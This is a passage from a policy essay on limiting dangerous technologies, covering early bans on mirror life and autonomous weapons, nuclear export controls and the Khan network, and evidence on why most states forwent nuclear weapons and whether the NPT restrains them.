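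So far this is mostly an agreement among scientists. Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (July 2026) that governments had not yet set out any policy. RBC-Ukraine reported in *Дзеркальне життя* that American government documents mention mirror organisms and that the White House might be preparing restrictions, but that is weak evidence of a policy.

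A ban on mirror organisms would disrupt very little today, because nobody has a product that needs a living mirror cell. Deciding what the ban should cover is harder. A ban only on mirror cells that reproduce would be easy to define, but it would apply only to the last step, when it may be too late. RBC-Ukraine's article describes mirror ribosomes, the machines that would build a mirror cell's proteins, as a direct step towards mirror life. Banning them would give more warning, but it would also take away a promising way to make mirror proteins for medicine. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

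### Autonomous weapons

Warnings about autonomous weapons, which select targets and use force against them without human intervention, also came early. The members of the CCW set up an expert group in 2014, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021), and Trager notes that thousands of AI and robotics researchers have signed a letter calling for a ban. He worries that an army could produce these weapons in very large numbers, since each one doesn't need an operator. They might also behave in ways their designers didn't predict, and a government might not be able to tell who had sent them.

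The talks have produced principles but no ban. Since 2019 the members have accepted that people must remain responsible for the use of these weapons. At the 2021 Review Conference many countries wanted to begin negotiating a treaty, but Russia, the United States and others opposed it. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The conference only told the expert group to continue its work.

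No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can't bind states to a treaty. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In the latest vote, in October 2026, 163 states supported a call for negotiations. The five states that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

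In September 2026, after years of argument about what the term covers, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). At the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries tried to start negotiations on rules but failed (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). The conference instead gave government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said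 a binding treaty was still possible, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

Armies are already developing autonomous weapons. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but not yet on a wide scale. If that is right, there is still some time to ban the weapons before they are widely deployed, though not before they are first used.

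A ban on autonomous weapons would require armies to give up much more than the laser protocol did. Trager expects these weapons to become useful because they may strike precisely and keep their operators out of danger. Violations would also be hard to detect. An inspector looking at a drone can't easily tell whether a person has to approve each strike, and a software update could change that overnight. Trager thinks reliable checks would require monitoring so invasive that some states would refuse it.

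He therefore suggests letting a few states keep the technology in return for helping to stop its spread, and giving the others security guarantees. Another option is to ban only the simpler versions, which many actors could obtain. Either would be partial prevention, much closer to the nuclear treaty than to the laser ban. Diplomats at the 2021 conference also said that a ban would be of little use if dozens of countries without such weapons signed it but the producers did not.

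### What makes an early ban easier

The three cases suggest that four conditions help. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Condition | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Mirror life, 2026 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little military or commercial value | Mostly | Yes, for whole organisms | No |
| Good substitutes | Yes, other weapons and dazzlers | Yes, separate mirror molecules | Partly, remotely piloted weapons |
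| Few capable developers | Yes | Yes, nobody can do it yet | No |
| Visible line between allowed and forbidden | Only once someone uses the weapon | Only at the last step | Poor |
| Result so far | Ban on use and transfer, apparently kept | Warnings from scientists, no treaty | More talks, no ban |

Low value is probably the most important condition, because it makes the others easier to meet. A valuable technology attracts more developers, and they have more reason to look for loopholes. The laser ban has a blurry line, but few armies have had much reason to exploit it. Trager explains the treaties on chemical and biological weapons in a similar way. Some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons available, so checking that others complied seemed less essential to them. (The Soviet Union violated the biological treaty on a large scale all the same.)

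An early ban on poison gas failed to keep it out of World War I. The Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited its use in war, as Trager recounts. Gas shells looked like a good candidate for an early ban because no army depended on them, ordinary explosive shells were available, and few countries had the chemical industry to make them in quantity. But in April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium. Germany could argue that this was allowed because the ban covered only projectiles, but both sides were soon firing gas shells as well.

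The war had made gas more useful, because armies stuck in trenches wanted anything that might break the enemy's line. The ban on bombing from balloons had weakened even earlier. It lasted five years, and when diplomats tried to renew it in 1907, Germany and France were among the powers that refused, because flying machines had begun to look useful. A ban that meets all four conditions when states sign it can stop meeting the most important one within a generation.

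In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some genetic engineering experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The research had great scientific promise and soon had commercial value, and many laboratories could do it. Even so, the pause seems to have held fairly well until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. But the scientists were only postponing their experiments, a much smaller sacrifice than giving them up for good.

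### Bans on weapons that nobody wanted

Early bans may work mainly on weapons that armies would have left unused anyway. Suppose diplomats consider 100 new weapons. Armies want 50 of them and would leave 45 of the other 50 unused even without a treaty. If states ban only the 50 unwanted weapons, 90 percent of the bans will seem to work, even though none changed anything. Trager comes close to this view when he writes that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful.

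Imperiale and Casadevall reject the creation of mirror organisms, but they have long supported experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. Wain-Hobson, who opposes those experiments, argues that the experiments fail the same test the two experts apply to mirror organisms. If he is right, they have judged work that laboratories already do more leniently than an experiment that nobody can do yet.

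But low demand can also result from the ban. Trager points out that only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that a scientist could not openly admit to working on them. Weapons that nobody can work on openly will probably improve more slowly and attract fewer buyers. Trager also thinks leaders who wanted to shock their enemies or their own people would probably have used biological weapons more without the treaty banning them, though he says it is impossible to be sure. There was at least some demand for blinding lasers, since the United States had systems in development and a Chinese company had one for sale in the year of the ban.

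A ban can matter even when almost nobody wants the technology, if a single exception is enough to cause the harm. Suppose 200 laboratories will one day be able to make a mirror bacterium, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing it. The chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If a strong norm, backed by funders and journals, cuts each laboratory's chance to 0.05 percent, the overall chance falls to about 10 percent.

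Military records from just before a ban would help show whether the treaty ended a weapons programme or the military was already abandoning it. The treaty probably mattered if the programme had money and support from commanders and then ended soon after the treaty, but probably didn't if the budget was already shrinking. Historians could also compare banned weapons with unbanned ones of similar value, or treaty members with non-members that face similar threats.

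The best evidence would come from a weapon that became more useful after it was banned. Armies certainly wanted anti-personnel landmines, but the ban on them did not come early. Armies had already laid huge numbers of them by 1997, when a group of willing states banned them. In 2021 A News described them as practically outlawed worldwide, and Stern reported that starting with willing states and then pressuring the rest had largely worked. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they decided they might need landmines. Most members have stayed, but most of them don't border Russia.

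Laboratories' refusal to make mirror life hasn't been tested in this way yet. It would be if a company found a profitable use for a living mirror cell and the laboratories able to make one had to decide whether to keep refusing.

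## Denying the materials and equipment

The atomic bomb has already been invented, but governments can still try to keep its ingredients away from people who want to build one. The chokepoint is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs, because neither can be mined ready for use.

More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which can't sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent. The two are chemically almost identical, so separating them takes a specialised enrichment plant. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms in reactor fuel, and extracting it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel takes another specialised plant.

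The IAEA counts these materials in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. This is roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for some waste. Inspectors use it to judge how much missing material would matter, but a smaller amount could work. The world has more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, mostly in military hands. That is on the order of 40,000 significant quantities, so stealing one part in 40,000 might be enough for a bomb.

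### How denial works

Supplier countries usually begin by agreeing on a list of goods to control. In 1974 nuclear exporters agreed on a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on them. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, suppliers added a second list for dual-use goods such as certain machine tools. The lists help firms and customs officers recognise sensitive orders, but they also show buyers which orders would attract attention. A buyer may be able to avoid the controls by ordering ordinary materials and making the listed part domestically.

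If only one country enforces a list, the buyer can go to another. India's nuclear test in 1974 led the main exporters to meet in London and agree on common rules, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into national law. The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, does much the same for chemical and biological goods. These agreements make it harder for a buyer to get from one member what another has refused, but they don't bind outsiders. Members can also make exceptions, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in 2008 when it waived its main restriction for India.

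Governments apply the rules to individual sales through licences. A firm that wants to export a listed item tells its government who the buyer is and what the item is for. Officials check the buyer, may ask for a signed promise about the final use, and can refuse the licence. Many countries also have a catch-all rule, which requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows it is going to a weapons programme. Buyers usually evade these checks through a front company in a country with weak controls. The company states a harmless purpose and then passes the goods on.

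Licensing also blocks some legitimate purchases. Suppose an office handles 10,000 applications a year, and ten of them secretly serve a weapons programme. If officials catch 90 percent of the ten and wrongly refuse 2 percent of the rest, they stop nine dangerous sales, miss one, and refuse about 200 legitimate applications.

Authorities can still seize goods in transit, which is called interdiction. Since 2003 the United States and many other countries have cooperated on this through the Proliferation Security Initiative. But officials have to know which container to open, and at sea they generally need permission from the country whose flag the ship flies. Interdiction also can't stop an engineer from taking his knowledge abroad.

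The last measure is to remove material from badly guarded sites. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or about 20 significant quantities, out of a factory in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had inherited the uranium from the Soviet Union. More than 30 countries have since given up all the highly enriched uranium they had. Once the material is gone, nobody has to guard the site perfectly forever. But the owner has to agree to the removal, and the programme covers very little of the military stocks that make up most of the total.

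Denial can also give countries a reason to make materials and equipment themselves. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, describes an example in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). To keep plutonium out of circulation, the United States and others promoted reactors that were poor at producing weapons-grade plutonium. Those reactors needed enriched uranium, which in the 1950s and 1960s came mainly from the nuclear powers. To escape this dependence, buyers began developing their own enrichment technology. Their case for doing so grew stronger in 1973, when the United States briefly stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because it feared it couldn't meet demand.

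Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, similarly conclude that denial since the Cold War has "slowed but rarely stopped" determined governments seeking dual-use capabilities, and has also encouraged them to develop their own. They find that cooperative arrangements, in which countries may have a technology if they accept rules and checks, have looked weaker but worked better and lasted longer.

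### The Khan network

The worst known failure of nuclear export controls began when an employee stole information. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, German and Dutch company. Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the two kinds of uranium. In 1975 Khan took design and supplier information home for Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistan bought much of what it needed through foreign middlemen, and Khan later sold nuclear technology through a similar network.

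Khan supplied centrifuge designs and parts to Iran from about 1987, to North Korea in the 1990s, and to Libya from 1997. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. According to Kemp, Khan made offers to Iraq and Syria too. For the Libyan order, a factory in Malaysia made components and traders in Dubai shipped them on. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

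Khan's business lasted about sixteen years. Montgomery recounts in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They had infiltrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow parts from the factory. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, intercepted on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Khan confessed in early 2004, and Pakistan put him under house arrest. The New York Times, quoted in Sierra Club's *Dangerous Liaisons*, called the network the largest of its kind in history.

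Montgomery nevertheless counts the affair as a net success for nonproliferation, because he thinks Khan's help slowed his customers down. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a difficult design that Urenco had already abandoned, and he didn't know why the designers had made the choices they did. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine to pursue this design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own. Since all the customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies that discovered one program also knew what to look for in the others. North Korea did better, because it chose a superior Pakistani design and learned to make the parts itself, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium and so owed little to Khan.

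The comparison between six years and two is weaker than it looks. The countries that worked alone included Britain and the United States, and a country that turns to a smuggler may do so because it would have been slow anyway. The spies succeeded, but they let the network run for at least three years after they learned about the Libyan sales, and some of what it sold in that time could have reached customers they weren't watching.

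Kemp finds that experienced German engineers brought Iraq and South Africa closer to a usable centrifuge capability by giving them technically sound advice. Khan's documents were poor, which may have limited the damage as much as the export controls did.

### Kemp's argument

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the attention paid to smugglers hides the bigger problem that nearly every state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or goods that exporters could control. Ordinary industry has improved since then, so competent engineers can make a machine that once required the best in the world.

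Uranium enrichment plants can now be much smaller than they once were, which makes them much harder to find. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's comparison of a wartime American plant, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The centrifuge plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

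Secrecy failed early to contain centrifuge technology. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release, the American government paid him to repeat the work and let his reports become public between 1958 and 1960. It then tried to have centrifuge research classified throughout the West, but within a decade nine countries had working centrifuge programmes.

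Kemp's main evidence is the history of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. By his count, 17 began with simple machines that export restrictions don't effectively control, and 14 reached a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. (Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives the second number as 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.) Where the dates are known, development took an average of 25 months. Australia was the slowest at almost six years, with a team that never had more than six people.

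If that is right, export controls can delay a determined state but not stop it. Kemp therefore wants governments to address the reasons states want the bomb. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that most countries able to make weapons material have stopped short of building weapons, more for political reasons than technological ones.

The history doesn't show how often a country that tries will succeed, because Kemp's 20 cases are all successes. Libya tried and made little progress, and Kemp says that running a research programme is still hard for some governments. The 25 months also cover only the development of a machine ready for mass production, after which the country still has to build and run the plant and then make a weapon. An early American study, described by the National Security Archive, covered more of the work and estimated that a highly industrial country would need about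 five years to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges, and a non-industrial one about eight. The non-industrial country would also need outside help and would struggle to keep its plant secret. That estimate is decades old, and better tools and published research have presumably shortened the times.

Experts also disagree about whether countries needed outside help to build centrifuges. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea relied on foreign purchases because they couldn't make centrifuges on their own. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran already had programmes before help arrived, and that these would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Neither claim can be tested directly. The countries' smuggling is some evidence against Kemp, since governments that could easily have made everything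 at home had little reason to take that risk. But they may have misjudged which way was faster, as Pakistan apparently did.

Much of the missing ability is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Montgomery thinks this is why blueprints and even finished machines so often help buyers less than they expected. Engineers who have never built a device don't know which small deviations matter, and they have trouble working out what went wrong in a complex system. Controls make this worse by forcing them to find their own solutions. Jenkins notes that Kemp accepts this, and also that controls can keep a state from building high-performance machines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* adds that some of the parts and tools are unusual enough for governments to monitor their trade, so a state that tries to buy them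 abroad risks exposure.

Delay can stop some programmes, because the longer a programme takes, the more likely it is to end before it produces a bomb. Suppose a programme has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, perhaps because the government falls, changes its mind or gets caught. If it needs five years, it has a 59 percent chance of finishing. If export controls stretch it to ten years, the chance drops to 35 percent. If a government will keep going whatever happens, the controls only delay its bomb.

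### Printers, AI and satellites

New technology could help either proliferators or those trying to stop them. A 3-D printer builds an object from a digital file, which is much easier to smuggle than the parts themselves. But Montgomery finds no evidence that printing has made nuclear, biological or chemical weapons easier to get. The printers need skilled operators and have trouble with larger components, and exporters already control some of the metal powders used in printing. Printing centrifuges wouldn't hide an enrichment plant either, because they would give off as much heat as ordinary ones. Heat helped analysts identify a probable secret enrichment site in North Korea.

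AI might speed up component design, but it might also help analysts spot a suspicious plant or purchase. In one trial that Montgomery cites, a system searching news articles missed proliferation risks that experts already knew about. The trial dates from 2021, before today's language models, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. An AI system that could diagnose a failing machine as well as a visiting engineer would also weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge, on which much of Montgomery's argument depends.

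Remote sensing, meaning observation by satellites and drones, has so far mostly helped those trying to detect weapons programmes. Amateur and academic analysts have found North Korean launch sites and new Chinese missile fields in commercial images. But their published findings also show governments what to hide better. Montgomery expects such moves and countermoves to leave the overall balance roughly unchanged. Herzog (2025) is less confident, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes an intensifying race between technologies for hiding weapons programmes and technologies for detecting them. Governments have been slow to cooperate on detection. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* reports that they again neglected tools such as AI-driven monitoring at a 2025 meeting to prepare the NPT review conference.

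### A test for denial

Nuclear weapons are an unusually good case for denial, and even there it leaks. Whether it could work for something else depends mainly on five questions:

- How many suppliers are there? Each extra one has to join the agreement and enforce it.
- Are there substitutes? A buyer who can use another ingredient, or make it at home, doesn't need the supplier.
- Can outsiders see production and trade? If not, they learn about a leak only when it is too late to act.
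- How much peaceful demand is there? More honest buyers mean higher costs and better cover for dishonest ones.
- Does the requirement shrink over time? If the same result takes less material or a smaller plant every year, a control that works today will stop working.

Gallagher and colleagues use a similar but longer list, and add that trying to deny access to technology that is almost entirely software is likely to fail. Of the five emerging technologies they assessed, only hypersonic missiles and related technology seemed both feasible and desirable to deny, and only if the aim was to limit the number of countries that had it.

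The table applies the five questions to four cases. The ratings are rough.

| Question | Fissile material | Chemical precursors | Pathogens | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers? | Yes | No | No, nature is one of them | Yes |
| Few substitutes? | Yes | Often not | No | Partly, older chips can do some of the work |
| Visible? | Large plants yes, small ones barely | Poorly | Hardly at all | Large data centres yes, single chips no |
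| Little peaceful demand? | Yes for weapons-grade, no for reactor fuel | No | No, research and medicine need them | No |
| Stable requirement? | Yes for the material, no for the plant | Mostly | No | No |
| Prospects for denial | Good against groups, weaker against states | Modest | Poor | Good for a time |

Precursors are the chemicals used to make chemical weapons, and many have ordinary industrial uses. One ingredient of mustard gas is also used to make ink. In the 1980s a Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, sold Iraq large amounts of the ingredient, and a Dutch court later convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Controls can catch an order of that size, but a small order is hard to spot among thousands of normal sales.

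Pathogens are even harder to control, because they reproduce. A thief who steals a small living sample may be able to grow more, which is impossible with plutonium. Inspectors can therefore learn little about what has gone missing by counting stocks, the basis of nuclear safeguards. As DNA synthesis gets cheaper, some people may not need a sample at all.

Advanced chips look more like fissile material. Only a handful of companies make them. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that computing power is probably the limiting factor for AI, and that outsiders can find and monitor the large clusters of machines used to train models. But the suppliers are in several countries, and Emily Kilcrease considered their cooperation vital to American controls, in an argument that *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025) revisits. Chips do badly on the last question,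 because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computing power.

The amount of uranium or plutonium in a bomb hasn't shrunk in the same way, even if the plant has. Kemp's argument is about states that can build such a plant. He thinks loosely organised terrorist groups may still be unable to build one, so locking up existing material remains worthwhile even if every government could make its own.

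## Why most states never built the bomb

If Kemp is right that nearly every state could now build a centrifuge plant, export controls can't be the main reason so few states have the bomb. Only ten have ever built one: the nine that have it today and South Africa, which gave its weapons up. The five recognised nuclear powers had all tested a weapon by 1964. The other five followed over the next four decades, the last being North Korea, which held its first test in 2006. No other state is known to have built one since.

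Experts expected many more states to build the bomb than did. In 1957 American intelligence listed ten leading candidates, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, and thought Sweden would probably have its first weapons in about 1961, according to Potter's *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (2010).

In the best-known forecast, President Kennedy told reporters on 21 March 1963 that he saw the possibility of a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons (quoted in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*). Kennedy was warning of a danger, and his figure went well beyond the list in a secret study he had received a month earlier. Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk that in this study Defense Secretary Robert McNamara named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan,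 South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them did build it, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. McNamara was much further off in expecting many other states to follow soon afterwards as the cost fell.

After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more potential nuclear powers. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built the bomb since then.

Many forecasters assumed that any state able to build the bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability had yet resisted the temptation. But the forecasts may have helped to prevent the spread they predicted. Fear of a world with 25 nuclear powers gave governments a reason to negotiate a treaty, and they agreed on one five years after Kennedy's warning.

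### Programmes that stopped

More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, according to a count by the political scientist Philipp Bleek cited in *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the future of the NPT. Ten of them built a weapon, and more than 20 stopped short. "Exploring" can mean anything from a committee's study to a plant that makes bomb material, so those 20 or more states did not necessarily all have serious programmes. Because governments keep such work secret, historians disagree about when many programmes began and ended. According to Potter, most countries with civilian nuclear energy programmes considered a military one at some point.

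Sweden was one of the more serious cases. It was neutral, so no ally had promised to defend it, and the Soviet Union lay across the Baltic Sea. Swedish defence researchers began studying the bomb soon after Hiroshima, and by the late 1950s the armed forces wanted small nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Sweden had its own uranium and planned reactors that could produce plutonium without imported fuel. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. The government kept putting off the decision while allowing research that it said was for protection against nuclear weapons. During the delay, officers realised that nuclear weapons would take money from aircraft and ships, and many lost interest. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons research in the early 1970s.

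South Africa went further and had built six bombs by the end of the 1980s, using uranium enriched in its own plant. Its apartheid government was isolated abroad and worried about Soviet-backed forces in Angola. In 1989 a new president, F. W. de Klerk, decided to end the programme. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Some historians think that white leaders also didn't want a future black majority government to inherit the weapons. Technicians had taken the bombs apart by the time South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk revealed that they had existed in 1993.

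South Africa is the only state that has given up a whole nuclear arsenal it built itself. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their soil in 1991, in return for economic help and security assurances, but they never had full control of them.

### Gains and losses

Most explanations of this restraint concern what a government expects to gain or lose by building the bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 2 units by building the bomb, through expense and foreign hostility, and 10 by facing a nuclear-armed neighbour without one. If p is the chance that the neighbour gets the bomb, the government's expected loss from going without is 10p, so it is better off without the bomb as long as p is below 20 percent. An ally's protection might reduce the loss from 10 to 4, which would raise that limit to 50 percent. The threat of sanctions might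 instead increase the loss from building the bomb from 2 to 4, which would raise the limit to 40 percent. Inspections can lower p, or at least the government's estimate of it.

Both superpowers used alliances in this way. After India's test, the United States renewed its promises to protect its non-nuclear allies in Europe and Asia, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. South Korea began a secret programme in the 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and backed down after American officials made clear that the alliance was at stake.

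The political scientist Etel Solingen doubts that such guarantees explain much. As Potter summarises her work, Japan's interest in the bomb didn't rise and fall with its confidence in American protection. Superpower commitments didn't lead Israel, Pakistan, Iraq or North Korea to renounce the bomb, while Egypt, Libya, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all renounced it for reasons unrelated to the lack of a guarantee. Potter finds her evidence inconclusive, though the few statistical studies generally agree with her. Those studies could easily underestimate the effect of guarantees, however, because a superpower has most reason to protect a state that feels threatened and might otherwise build a bomb. Protected states could therefore look no more restrained than others even if the protection works.

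A country's wealth alone does little to explain whether it built the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea built it while they were poor, and Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would eat grass or leaves if necessary. Most of the rich countries that could have afforded the bomb never built it. Solingen thinks the larger cost is to trade and investment, and that it matters most to governments whose supporters depend on the world economy. In her comparison of nine states in East Asia and the Middle East, governments that favoured open trade were less likely to pursue the bomb.

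Potter checked this explanation against the three states that inherited Soviet weapons. It fits Ukraine best, because Ukrainian leaders feared economic collapse and the loss of Crimea more than a foreign attack, and knew they would lose access to foreign capital and technology if they kept the weapons. In Kazakhstan the economic link was weaker, and leaders used the weapons as bargaining chips. The explanation fits Belarus least, because its leader at the time, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who considered the weapons immoral and unnecessary.

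A leader's personality probably matters too, since a different leader in Belarus might have bargained harder. Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, argues that few leaders have ever wanted the bomb, and that those who do are nationalists driven by both fear and pride. If he is right, much of the nonproliferation regime's apparent success consists of forbidding something few leaders wanted. The same may be true of the ban on blinding lasers.

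Whether leaders want the bomb can depend on norms, the shared expectations about how a respectable state behaves. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960, and they attribute this partly to the new norm. They argue that states that became independent later saw being non-nuclear as part of being a good member of the international community.

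The falling share of states with nuclear weapons programmes is weak evidence on its own that norms held states back. Dozens of colonies became independent in the 1960s, and most were too poor to build a bomb whether or not they wanted one. If 10 of 80 states have programmes and 60 poor states then appear, the share drops from 12.5 to about 7 percent without any government changing its mind. Case studies also give little sign that norms alone were decisive. But governments bound themselves in ways that the treaty didn't require. Latin American and Caribbean states agreed in 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, and all 33 countries eventually signed. Similar zones now cover the whole Southern Hemisphere.

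### The bargain in the treaty

The NPT combines several of these incentives. According to the German research institute SWP in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), the treaty has a strategic core in which states do without the bomb because they expect their rivals to do the same, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help anyone else get it. Negotiators added the promises of peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament later. Diplomats argue mostly about these additions, but SWP thinks the core matters more to a state's security. A government can be angry about slow disarmament and still prefer that its neighbours have no bomb.

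The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes. The treaty grew stronger partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it to work. According to *Durable institution under fire?*, the two superpowers wanted to keep their military advantage and their influence over allies, and feared that smaller states would drag them into a nuclear war. After the Cold War, American support became especially important.

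Scholars disagree about how much the treaty achieved. Solingen found that most of the restrained governments she studied had decided against the bomb before they ratified it. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons after joining. Lawrence Scheinman, writing before the 1995 conference that extended the treaty indefinitely, concluded that other factors could explain almost every national decision. He still thought the treaty necessary, because it changed the circumstances in which governments decided. For example, it can give more influence to officials who oppose the bomb, or to electricity companies that would lose foreign fuel and equipment if their government broke the rules.

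### Measuring the treaty's effect

Comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with non-members cannot by itself show the treaty's effect, because states chose whether to join, and those that never wanted the bomb had the least to lose by joining. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want the bomb and the other 80 join. Members will then start no programmes and non-members may start many, even if the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes two kinds of member that the treaty does restrain. Some wanted the bomb but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get nuclear technology, and then found inspections and the threat of punishment too great an obstacle. Others joined under leaders who had no interest in the bomb and later came under leaders who did, but who could not leave without revealing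 their intentions. From outside, both kinds can look just like members that never wanted the bomb.

Earlier statistical studies disagreed about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains its members. Of 13 that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found only a slight restraining effect, which was offset by the spread of civilian technology under the treaty. Bleek found that members were just as likely as non-members to start a weapons programme but less likely to finish it.

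In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for the fact that countries choose whether to join the Nonproliferation Treaty. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched members with nonmembers that looked very similar. Among the matched cases, the estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it, almost a sixfold difference.

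If the yearly probability q stayed constant and each year were independent of the others, the chance that a state would pursue the bomb at least once in 50 years would be

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

This gives about 97 percent outside the treaty and 44 percent inside it. These figures are only an illustration, and they are much too high for real members. If each of the 186 non-nuclear members had a 44 percent chance of pursuing the bomb, we would expect about 80 to do so. The CSIS essays name five that did so secretly (Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq), and longer lists add only a few. The figures are too high partly because a state working on a bomb this year will probably still be working on it next year, so the years are far from independent. The risk also differs enormously between countries such as Iraq and Iceland.

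The estimates are about pursuing the bomb, which is much more common than acquiring it. Of the five treaty members that CSIS names, only North Korea got the bomb, and it left the treaty three years before its first test.

Matching accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as dangerous rivals and the size of a country's industry, but not for private intentions. Suppose two governments face the same rivals and have the same industry, but one has quietly decided that the bomb would be useless. If that government joins the treaty and the other doesn't, researchers will wrongly attribute the difference in their behavior to the treaty. States that want the bomb have good reason to hide their intentions, so this error is probably present, and it would make the treaty look more effective than it is. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large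 to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably restrains some states, but the sixfold difference is better read as a rough upper estimate of its effect.

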